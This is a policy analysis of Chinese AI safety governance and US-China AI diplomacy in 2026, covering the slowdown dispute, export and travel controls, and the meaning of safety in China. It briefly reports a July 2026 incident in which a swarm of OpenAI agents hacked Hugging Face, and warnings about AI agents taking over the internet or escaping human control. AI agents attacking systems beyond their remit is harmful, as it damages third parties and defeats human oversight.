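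Sheehan expects official priorities on AI to change in the same order as they did for the internet, which he calls "control, harness, govern". With the internet, the Party first secured control of speech, then encouraged companies to spread the technology through the economy, and only later dealt with wider harms such as monopoly and misuse of personal data. He dates the control phase for AI to 2021–2023 and sees the "AI+" programme as the second phase. Rules on human-like chatbots, which officials completed in April 2026, mark the start of the third. If he is right, concerns about severe risks are reaching officials at a relatively good time. The pattern does not show whether officials will treat loss of control as a harm worth governing or focus on jobs and addiction in the third phase.

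The state's main project abroad is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which began in July 2026. Xi and a vice foreign minister promoted it at separate international meetings in late 2025, when Concordia AI still found the details sparse. The organisation fits the government's aims of leading developing countries, offering them technology and training, and reducing American influence over the rules. Xue has endorsed it as a way to carry out UN decisions.

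The organisation is less suited to the scientists' most urgent requests. The rules they want would have to bind the companies building the most capable models, and nearly all of those companies are in the United States and China. Russia, Brazil and Indonesia can join a testing programme or ask for help with data centres, but they cannot make OpenAI or DeepSeek stop a training run. This is probably why the London signers looked first to Washington and Beijing, even though several Chinese scientists prefer the UN. Beijing treats the two routes as compatible and called its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

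### The slowdown dispute of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the AI industry should slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed similar views. Amodei predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He wrote that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China, but that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. He asked the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

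Relations were already bad that week. On 8 September, American security agencies had accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models by training on their output, a method called distillation. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Beijing called the accusation groundless.

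China replied to Amodei's essay on Monday 14 September. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry was harsher, taking the essay as proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan observed that the ministry had treated one executive's personal essay as White House policy. Trump had played down calls for a slowdown the day before.

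Guo's answer is weak evidence that Beijing rejects slowing down as such. A reporter had asked him about an essay that proposed both a slowdown and measures to hold China back, and he did not say which part he considered fearmongering. On the same day, TC260 released version 3.0 of its safety framework, in which official experts warned that AI's self-acceleration might exceed human control. If Guo had meant that such fears were baseless, he would also have been dismissing that framework.

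Global Times gathered three researchers to comment:

- Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, called the proposal groundless and hostile. He said Amodei admitted that pacing would need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.
- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.
- Liu Shaoshan, who works on AI for robots in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding the fate of nations, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and stops being an ordinary business.

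Xiang's objection has force because a slowdown would hold globally only if China joined, and the essay called for Chinese restraint while proposing that China get fewer chips. The American counterargument is that a company can slow down without losing its lead only if its rivals are far enough behind. That makes sense for an American company, but it gives a Chinese company no reason to stay behind. Xiao's narrower point, about Anthropic's commercial interest, is a reason to examine the company's proposals closely, but it does not show that Anthropic's account of the danger is wrong. Xiao herself had argued in May that the idea of an AI race gives developers the wrong incentives on safety.

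Two days later, Global Times published Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, which quoted experts who treated both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China. House Speaker Mike Johnson had just opposed a moratorium, arguing that it would give China the lead. Politicians on both sides did use China as an argument. But if supporting a slowdown and opposing one both count as containment, these experts would not accept any American position on the question as sincere.

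Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhou Bowen were not among the researchers Global Times gathered, and they seem to have said nothing in public about Amodei's essay that month. They had done more than almost anyone in China to publicise the dangers he described. But if they had supported him, they would have appeared to side with an American company that wanted to keep chips from China, and dismissing his warning would have contradicted statements they had signed. Their silence therefore does not show what they thought about slowing down.

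### Chinese advisers answer again in Hong Kong

Some senior figures gave a clearer answer on 2 December, at a Hong Kong forum co-hosted by Tsinghua, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the National University of Singapore. Amodei and Altman had published new essays two days earlier. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new AI capabilities. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays the *South China Morning Post*'s account of the forum's discussion.

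Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He did not want restrictions to hinder AI because of "one concern or another", except for systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Such systems are a good part of what the IDAIS scientists fear, so Gao disagrees with them partly about how many systems should be restricted.

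Xue, who moderated the panel, warned that companies might not know in advance when one of their models would go beyond the limits they had set. If so, a rule that applies only to systems that can exceed their design could come too late, because nobody would know which systems it covered until one had exceeded its design. Regulators would need to test a wider class of models before release, or make companies wait while they investigated, which is close to what Amodei had proposed.

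Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategies, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than a few chief executives. He compared AI safety to civil aviation, where companies innovate under strict requirements. The comparison may support more regulation than he intended. Aviation authorities must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, regardless of demand, but China has no such certification for catastrophic risks from AI.

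Faisal concludes that the rejection now comes from China's research establishment as well as its government. This is true of Gao and Gong but overstates Xue's position. Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the forum quotes university leaders and Hong Kong's justice secretary on cooperation, education and the city's role as a bridge between China and the world, but does not mention the dispute.

### Geneva and the new official dialogue

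The Geneva talks in May 2024 failed more because the two governments had different purposes than because they disagreed about AI risk. Tarun Chhabra of the US National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese wanted export controls lifted.

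Later in 2024, after the US national security adviser visited Beijing, AI Safety in China reported that both governments still suggested a second round was likely. No second round took place. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by the former American diplomat Kimmel, says past efforts turned into airings of grievances or were derailed by unrelated disputes. The Trump administration had little interest at first. According to Gewirtz, senior officials openly mocked AI safety until they learned in 2026 what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to computer networks.

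Economic officials took over the 2026 talks. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, six days after the foreign ministry's reply to Amodei. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described candid and constructive exchanges on AI during economic and trade consultations. He Lifeng far outranks the head of a foreign ministry department and can ask several agencies to act. But the same people also negotiate about tariffs and chips, so safety could become something to trade. Singer argues that Washington should refuse any deal that exchanges chips for safety commitments, as it did in 2024.

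On the Chinese side, a June commentary in *People's Daily* also attached conditions to cooperation while welcoming it, according to Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026). In Washington, McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommends a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure on export controls. Such pressure might make Beijing value an agreement more, but it would also strengthen the Chinese argument that American talk of safety is a cover for containment.

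The September summit produced the dialogue and incident channel but no limits on what companies may build. Beijing could agree to this without reversing its reply to Amodei, because Guo had also called for joint work in that reply. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the Super Intelligence Dialogue is not specifically about machines that far exceed human ability.

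Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that the notification system could become the first US-China mechanism for AI crises. He thought the two sides could use it without strategic trust if they accepted that they share some weaknesses. He wanted named contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents. Earlier direct lines have not always worked. When American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

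In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Officials could have classified the attack as an ordinary crime, a safety failure or a threat to other countries' networks, because the agents came from an American company and attacked a private platform. Unless the governments agree beforehand on how to classify such cases, one may stay silent about an event that the other considers an emergency.

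### Whether the November round took place

No public evidence had emerged by early December that the November round had taken place. On 11 November Bessent said the two countries had launched a new AI dialogue, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), but he was probably referring to the arrangement agreed in September. Six days later the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Caixin's article of 24 November also referred to the meeting as upcoming. Officials may have postponed it or met without telling the press.

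Bessent expected to discuss checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary listed neither topic, although Chinese and American scientists have asked for both measures. The omission may mean that Beijing had not accepted the American agenda, or that it prefers short announcements.

Neither government has published a list of delegates, so it is unclear whether any Chinese scientist was one. Scientists have been more visible outside the official talks. In September, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) described an informal network of dialogues at universities and think tanks where American and Chinese experts discussed the shared dangers of AI. Sheehan would like the official dialogue to include regular technical conversations about testing models for severe risks. The Chinese side would then need people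 who run such tests, and most of them work at places like Shanghai AI Laboratory, outside the ministries that usually send delegates.

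## Limits on speech, travel and collaboration

Engineers who test frontier models in China may need official permission to join talks abroad. The Chinese government has published some of its limits on scientists as laws and regulations, but outsiders know of others only from people familiar with them who spoke anonymously to journalists. Limits on speech are the hardest to document, since scientists seldom explain why they avoid a subject. American rules also restrict collaboration between researchers from the two countries.

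### Supervision, secrets and data

Party regulations revised in 2021 make departmental Party organisations at public universities responsible for the political side of hiring, courses, textbooks and academic events. A department that wants to host foreign speakers on AI risk therefore has to satisfy its Party organisation. Universities rarely publicise a refusal, so outsiders can't tell how often Party organisations stop a meeting or change its programme. The steady run of international events at Tsinghua suggests that the Party organisations there are fairly comfortable with AI safety.

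The revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, requires staff with access to secrets to get approval before going abroad. It also covers "work secrets", meaning unclassified information that could do harm if leaked. The Data Security Law of 2021 and later rules require organisations to pass an official security assessment before sending "important data" out of the country.

These laws do not stop a professor from presenting a published paper on deceptive models. But officials could treat test results on how well a model can break into Chinese power networks as secret, as important data or as both. The definitions are broad, and an administrator who approves a risky disclosure has more to lose than one who refuses it. Administrators may therefore refuse disclosures that the laws allow, though this is an inference from their incentives.

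### Permission to travel

At the end of February 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Officials worried that travellers might divulge confidential information about China's progress (Timsina, 2025, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*) and that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. This was advice, not a ban, and GZERO Media (2025) writes that the warnings came from officials in technology hubs such as Beijing and Shanghai.

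Fifteen months later, agencies had begun to require approval for overseas trips by selected founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report from anonymous sources. Officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. Some engineers at private companies already had to report their trips, but usually did not have to wait for approval. Prominent university researchers and nuclear scientists had faced travel restrictions for years, but extending them to private business was new.

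In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the report, adds that the requirement was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear how many families were covered.

The State Council had meanwhile published a regulation on leaving and entering the country. Premier Li Qiang signed it in July, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), and it took effect on 15 September. Three of its provisions matter for scientists, in the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026):

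- The commerce ministry and other central departments may bar a citizen from leaving if that person has broken the rules on export controls or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no maximum length for the ban.
- The authorities must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.
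- Border officials may ask travellers for documents and electronic data to check why they are travelling, and anyone who writes a letter of invitation is responsible for its accuracy.

The exception to the duty to give reasons could easily cover a dispute over AI technology, in which case a researcher might not learn of a travel ban until they reached the airport.

Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, read the regulation fairly narrowly. They write that it does not let authorities bar people from leaving China solely because of their job or employer, and that it creates no general system of exit approval. If they are right, the approvals that Bloomberg describes must have some other basis, perhaps unpublished instructions or employers' internal rules. Song and Guan also distinguish an employer's refusal to approve a trip from a ban that border officers enforce. Either can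 keep a scientist from attending a conference, but written reasons are required only for the formal ban.

Scholars outside China see more room for abuse. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said that officials could define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily, and that only actual cases would show outsiders how China uses the power, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Before the regulation, authorities investigating Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, stopped two of the company's co-founders from leaving China, the *Financial Times* reported.

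The best-known figures in the safety dialogues have still been able to travel. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi spoke in Washington in April 2026, and two leaders of Concordia AI visited San Francisco in October, after the regulation took effect. The reported restrictions mainly target people who know how a company builds its models, and professors of public policy know little about that. But the restrictions could exclude engineers from the official dialogue between Washington and Beijing, which would need them for technical talks on testing.

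Organisers can avoid part of the problem by meeting in China, but some foreigners hesitate to go there. Chong mentioned Min Zin, an American political analyst whom Chinese authorities detained in Yunnan province in June 2026. The US government said China was holding him improperly, while the Chinese government said he was suspected of breaking Chinese law.

### Foreign money

China's law on foreign nonprofits, in force since 2017, limits who can pay for independent work. A foreign nonprofit must either register an office with the police, which requires an approved Chinese sponsor, or carry out a temporary activity with a Chinese partner that files the paperwork. Otherwise, Chinese organisations and individuals may not accept its money. American and British philanthropists have paid for much of the early research on catastrophic AI risks in their own countries, but the law makes it difficult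 for them to do the same in China. This helps explain why Concordia AI relies partly on consulting.

Beijing moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms after the Manus sale, ThePrint reports. In July 2026 officials discussed restricting funding for AI start-ups and considered treating the theft or leak of a Chinese company's model technology as a national-security offence, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). A private company that tests models for safety could find both foreign grants and foreign investment hard to get.

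### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies for export control, 23 of them in AI. The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft came out as China and the United States were making progress on their AI safety dialogue, as PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) noted.

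The ministries proposed to prohibit exports of 14 of the technologies and to require licences for the other 26. Exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code would be banned, while AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need a licence. The ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or central government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

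The ministries' export controls would still allow a good deal of research. In Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said the controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Companies would get automatic licences to release AI technology as open source, do joint research with foreign resources or help write international standards. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The spokesperson said the controls would help keep AI under human control and prevent misuse, including by non-state actors.

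Suppose a Shanghai laboratory has written an unpublished AI tool for finding software flaws, and wants to share it with the British safety institute. The laboratory would probably need a licence, although it might get one automatically if the two were doing joint research. If it had already published the tool, the controls would not apply. A system that writes self-modifying malware, which a safety team might build to test defences, would be on the prohibited list, so the laboratory could not send it abroad.

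The export list and the exit regulation together create a risk for individuals, since someone who breaks the technology rules may lose permission to travel. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether remote access, a portable device or even a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology. A careful researcher at a closed-door workshop might therefore discuss only published results, and foreign colleagues would learn little that they could not have read already.

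### American restrictions

The US Commerce Department added BAAI to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in March 2025. It linked a group of newly listed organisations, including BAAI, to advanced AI and computing for Chinese users with close ties to the military. BAAI rejected the accusation. American exporters need a licence to supply a listed organisation with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, and should normally expect a refusal. The rules don't cover published research, so Americans can still read BAAI's papers and speak at its conference. A joint project involving unpublished code would need legal advice first, and many universities would probably decline for that reason alone.

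Graylin and colleagues found at the World AI Conference in July 2026 that export controls and Entity List designations had replaced tariffs as the main Chinese grievance. RANE reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department also blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models. Chinese laboratories cannot include a model in their safety comparisons while such a block lasts.

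American visa rules affect younger researchers most. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 bars from the United States many Chinese graduate students and visiting researchers with ties to institutions that the American government links to China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the government would "aggressively revoke" visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Donald Trump soon said that Chinese students were welcome. Such reversals make it risky to plan a career around a joint project, even for people who get visas.

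Some members of Congress have wanted to go much further. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese organisations. Later that year the House of Representatives added a provision to its defence bill that would have denied federal research money to scientists who work with certain Chinese institutions, but Congress left it out of the final law. Neither proposal had an exception broad enough to cover the safety research that the IDAIS scientists want the two countries to share.

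### Open and closed subjects

Chinese experts can be very blunt about machines, somewhat blunt about companies and much more careful about the state.

| Subject | What Chinese experts say in public |
|---|---|
| Human extinction and loss of control | Frequent warnings, including in *People's Daily* |
| Technical failures | Detailed test results, some of them embarrassing for Chinese models |
| Companies' safety practices | Open criticism, though often of the industry as a whole |
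| AI in war | Proposals for rules that would bind several countries, with little about China's own programmes |
| State surveillance | Some general legal proposals, but little criticism of particular police systems |
| Censorship as a safety goal | Acceptance of the legal duty, with little debate about whether it belongs under "safety" |
| China's leaders | Praise or silence |

A wide range of AI safety topics can be discussed openly. Between May and October 2026, headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter covered the danger of AI-assisted biology, ByteDance's new safety department, and whether it is safe for China to give away its best models.

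The Nanjing draft of an AI law does address large-scale surveillance, but would ban it only when it is unlawful, so any surveillance the law permits could continue. Foreign researchers are much more specific. According to the summary in AllMind AI's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute describes how the Chinese authorities use language models in censorship, policing, courts and prisons. None of the IDAIS statements discusses these uses.

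There is no sign that the academic Zhou Bowen lost any of his posts over his article criticising the treatment of AI safety as an afterthought. He criticised developers as much as officials, and he wanted the state to do more.

In the summer of 2024, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, objected to a government plan for a national internet identity system, arguing that it would let the authorities monitor everything people do online. The social network Weibo removed her post, although the government was inviting public comments on the plan. The system took effect the following year.

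Xu Zhangrun, another Tsinghua law professor, received the harshest treatment after he criticised Xi Jinping's rule in a 2018 essay. Tsinghua suspended him in 2019, and in 2020 the police detained him for several days and the university dismissed him. Neither Lao nor Xu works on AI safety, so their cases do not show how the authorities would treat a computer scientist. But scientists at Tsinghua will know what happened to Xu, and they do not need an explicit instruction to see that criticising Xi is far more dangerous than warning that AI could cause human extinction.

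### Whether politics determines what "safe" means

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, argues that these constraints affect the substance of safety work as well as what scientists say about it. He wrote in July 2025, after several Western observers had suggested that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety were converging. Colville agrees that scientists on both sides should talk about catastrophic risks, but he objects to the assumption that a Chinese company promising "AI safety" means what a Western researcher would mean.

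He bases this on standards that the authorities issued in March 2025 and that took effect that November. Developers must test a model with at least 2,000 questions, which they update every month. The standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. In sample questions that one of the drafting bodies helped to write, advocacy of human rights can count as a threat to state power, and academic research or public art as extremism.

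Colville also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's efforts. Alibaba's model named some but added official messages about national unity. Colville tested only three models with a handful of questions, but the answers are what one would expect from companies that have to pass the official test.

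The evidence about companies is strong. Ten of the 17 signatories of the 2024 safety commitments had contributed to the standards, and a company can't legally launch a public chatbot in China without meeting them. The minister of state security has also put political security first in his writing about AI. The evidence about scientists is weaker. Colville notes that two people who worked on the standards also co-wrote a paper on international AI safety. This could mean that they see political control as part of safety, or that they accepted it so that they could influence the other items on the list.

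People who take part in the dialogues often reply that Chinese colleagues are more candid in private. Singer and colleagues concluded from their interviews that the leading experts appear genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, while working under political constraints. Their finding is good evidence that the warnings are not a performance for foreigners. It does not rebut Colville, because a scientist can sincerely fear runaway AI and still have to help companies pass a censorship test.

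What Chinese experts say in private is also limited as evidence. Readers cannot check it, and the experts who agree to interviews are probably more open than those who refuse. Someone who speaks freely in private about losing control of AI may still avoid discussing military AI, where the legal risk is much greater. Private remarks also don't change the official standards.

### What silence can show

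A scientist's silence about a policy is informative only if that scientist would probably have spoken up if they disagreed. Suppose that 50 of 100 scientists oppose a policy, and that the 50 who support it say nothing. If objecting is safe and 45 of the opponents speak, only 5 of the 55 silent scientists oppose the policy, or about 9 per cent. If objecting is dangerous and only 5 speak, 45 of the 95 silent scientists oppose it, or about 47 per cent. That is close to the 50 per cent among all 100 scientists, so an observer learns almost nothing about a scientist's opinion from their silence.

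When Chinese experts say nothing about police surveillance or Xi's leadership, the subject may be sensitive or outside their work, so their silence doesn't show that they approve. Silence about a technical danger that their colleagues discuss freely is stronger evidence that they don't share the concern, because they would have little reason to hide it.

Joint statements are harder to interpret because the Western signers left out Chinese censorship and surveillance too, though no Chinese law stopped them from raising either at home. They may have wanted to protect their Chinese colleagues or to keep the text to dangers everyone could agree on. The omission is therefore partly a choice about the agenda, which makes it an unreliable measure of Chinese self-censorship.

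## How outside observers read Chinese statements

On the evening of 29 April 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, held a public discussion at the Capitol on whether AI threatens human survival. Two of his four guests, the Chinese professors Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined by video from China, so their appearance does not show that they could have travelled to Washington. The others were Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. The event lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). American critics had started attacking the event two days before it took place.

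### What Xue and Zeng said

Sanders asked whether Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Zeng did not think so, and said there was still no scientific evidence or practical method for keeping superintelligence safe enough, according to the full transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He also mentioned a statement on stopping superintelligence that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed, apparently the October 2025 appeal. He thought today's AI could also cause a catastrophe, because people believe it understands far more than it does.

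Zeng said people could lose control of AI by handing decisions over to it, or by being unable to tell whether, when and how to step in. He also said completely safe AI might be mathematically impossible, citing Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Their theorems show that no single procedure can settle every mathematical question or predict what every possible program will do. This rules out a universal safety checker but not a proof that a particular system is safe, so Zeng's claim goes further than the theorems support.

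Zeng disagreed with Krueger, who expected a superintelligence to push people aside, much as people have driven other species to extinction. Zeng called AI a mirror and said that all 94 types of risk in his institute's safety benchmark had a counterpart in human behaviour. He argued that if people became kinder to other animals, they might be able to raise an altruistic machine. He also wanted scientists to stay independent and base what they say on science rather than self-interest.

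Xue talked mostly about institutions. He said international efforts are fragmented because the risks are uncertain, technology changes faster than rules do, and geopolitics divides the main AI countries. He said China writes rules quickly and corrects them later, wants government and companies to stop playing "cat and mouse", and reserves heavy penalties for clear dangers to the public. He admitted that the system still had "weaknesses and problems here and there". He rejected the idea of a US-China AI race and proposed "safe zones" in which the two countries could cooperate despite their rivalry.

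When Sanders asked about children, Xue mentioned new Chinese rules meant to ensure that online information is accurate. Nobody on the panel pointed out that Chinese officials also control information to protect the Party's version of events.

### The reaction in Washington

Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Bessent said the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns but found them overstated, and that Americans should not discuss them in partnership with an adversary such as the Chinese Communist Party. Republican congressman Pat Harrigan pointed out that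 Beijing had just blocked Meta's purchase of Manus. He thought it absurd to give a country that was locking up its own AI a say in how Americans handle theirs. The *Washington Post* called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy in an editorial headline.

Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). He said competition did not rule out cooperation to make AI safe.

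Sanders's reply addresses the objection to meeting at all, but not Bessent's worry about who sets the standard. The transcript gives little support to that worry, since neither Chinese guest recommended an American law. It was Tegmark and Krueger who demanded tougher regulation in the United States.

CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reported that Bessent said from Beijing on 14 May that the two governments would set up an AI safety protocol, and that they could have a "wholesome" dialogue because the United States was in the lead. By then he and Sanders disagreed mainly about who should hold the talks. Xue had asked for cooperation on safety standards and protocols, which is close to what Bessent announced.

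### Four readings

Much of the American debate about slowing AI down depends on a judgement about China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes a common argument that the United States should slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. He had often heard people in the AI industry say they were not China experts and then defend a strategy that depended on that judgement. People who study China disagree about that judgement, and four of their readings matter most here.

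**Sincere concern is gaining influence.** Singer and colleagues describe how concern spread from a few scientists in the late 2010s, through the international forums of 2023, to the well-connected experts who built CnAISDA. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, argues that China has consistently signalled a willingness to engage since at least 2017. Its list of statements includes Zeng's warning to the UN Security Council that people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and extends to Xi's speech of July 2026.

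The best evidence for this reading came later, on 16 November 2026, when an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. However, the essay did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. MIRI's list has a different weakness, because a collection of only encouraging quotations does not show how common discouraging ones are.

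Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that Americans weigh safety against speed, while the Chinese authorities mainly weigh control against speed. The security ministry and the internet regulator want to keep control of information and social order. The planning and industry ministries want AI used widely, with a target of more than 90 per cent adoption of AI agents and similar technology by 2030. The scientists who worry about frontier risks have much less authority than either group.

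Lee's main evidence is the September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, beginning with hostile forces using fake audio and video to divide society. He warned that a convincing fabrication involving a senior leader could trigger unrest. He called for stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and more domestic technology, but not for slower development.

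Statements from Chinese companies also support Lee's reading. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Xue regards much the same idea as a line AI must not cross.

Lee admits that the camps overlap, since the internet regulator also supervises the committee behind China's AI safety framework. This overlap may help the scientists more than Lee allows, because a party that insists on controlling everything has its own reason to fear a machine that nobody can control. Some Chinese observers draw the opposite conclusion, that a strong state could simply shut such a machine down. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* report in the *Straits Times*, attributes much of the Chinese doubt about Western warnings to this confidence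 in government control.

**Safety talk serves China's standing.** Xiaomeng Lu, who saw a diplomatic motive in Xi's July speech, argues that a country that wants to lead has to address other countries' fears. In DigiChina's forum, she points out that more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state had signed the 2025 call for red lines, which gives Chinese leaders a reason to show that they share those concerns. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, similarly concludes that Beijing wants an equal say in setting international standards.

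A wish for status explains the timing well, because Xi gave his warning just as Beijing launched its own international AI organisation. But the concern may still be sincere, since governments often gain prestige by dealing with problems they fear.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith. He led US policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia. He thinks Beijing fears falling further behind the United States more than it fears terrorists with dangerous models, and sees safety talks as a way to get technology. His main evidence is the 2024 Geneva meeting, where the Chinese side complained about chip controls.

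McGuire also draws on the history of arms control. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire writes that Washington and Moscow achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis, but signed a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests within nine months of it. Chinese leaders have never had a comparable scare. He considers the 2024 agreement between the United States and China on human control of nuclear weapons sensible but exceptional, because neither country would give up a military advantage in any other area.

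McGuire's account of the talks is valuable because he was working on the policy at the time, but it covers only one meeting. A less sinister explanation is the gap between expertise and authority that the Asia Society found in both governments, which could make talks fail even if both sides meant well. McGuire wants tighter chip controls to widen the American lead from eight months to as much as two years, so that Beijing will want limits on both countries. But a longer lead would also give the United States less reason to accept limits on itself.

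Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment thought Trump was right to put AI on the agenda in May, and McGuire did not oppose talks. They disagree about what China would do with an agreement.

Several of these readings can be true at once, though each leads to different expectations. A scientist may be sincere, the ministries may listen only when it suits them, and diplomats may use the scientist's words to win goodwill. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) describes safety as having risen among Beijing's priorities while still being linked to geopolitical competition.

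| Reading | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere concern is gaining influence | The scientists' own proposals appear in rules for companies | Years of warnings and no such rule |
| Concern is real but weak | Good research and frank warnings, but rules that serve political control and growth | A limit on frontier models that clearly slows growth |
| Safety talk serves China's standing | Stronger warnings for foreigners than for Chinese audiences | Equally strong warnings in Party media |
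| Beijing will not negotiate in good faith | Chinese negotiators keep asking for chips in return for safety | A verifiable limit on Chinese models without a deal on chips |

### Ways to test the readings

The easiest test is to compare what a person says in Chinese and in English. Xue does well on it. In August 2026 he discussed AI that improves itself beyond human control on a Chinese television programme, which Yicai summarised. He suggested technical red lines similar to nuclear non-proliferation rules, and again said he wanted to end the "cat and mouse" relationship between government and companies. On Capitol Hill he had proposed joint work on safety standards and protocols but had not mentioned red lines, so his Chinese audience heard the stronger proposal.

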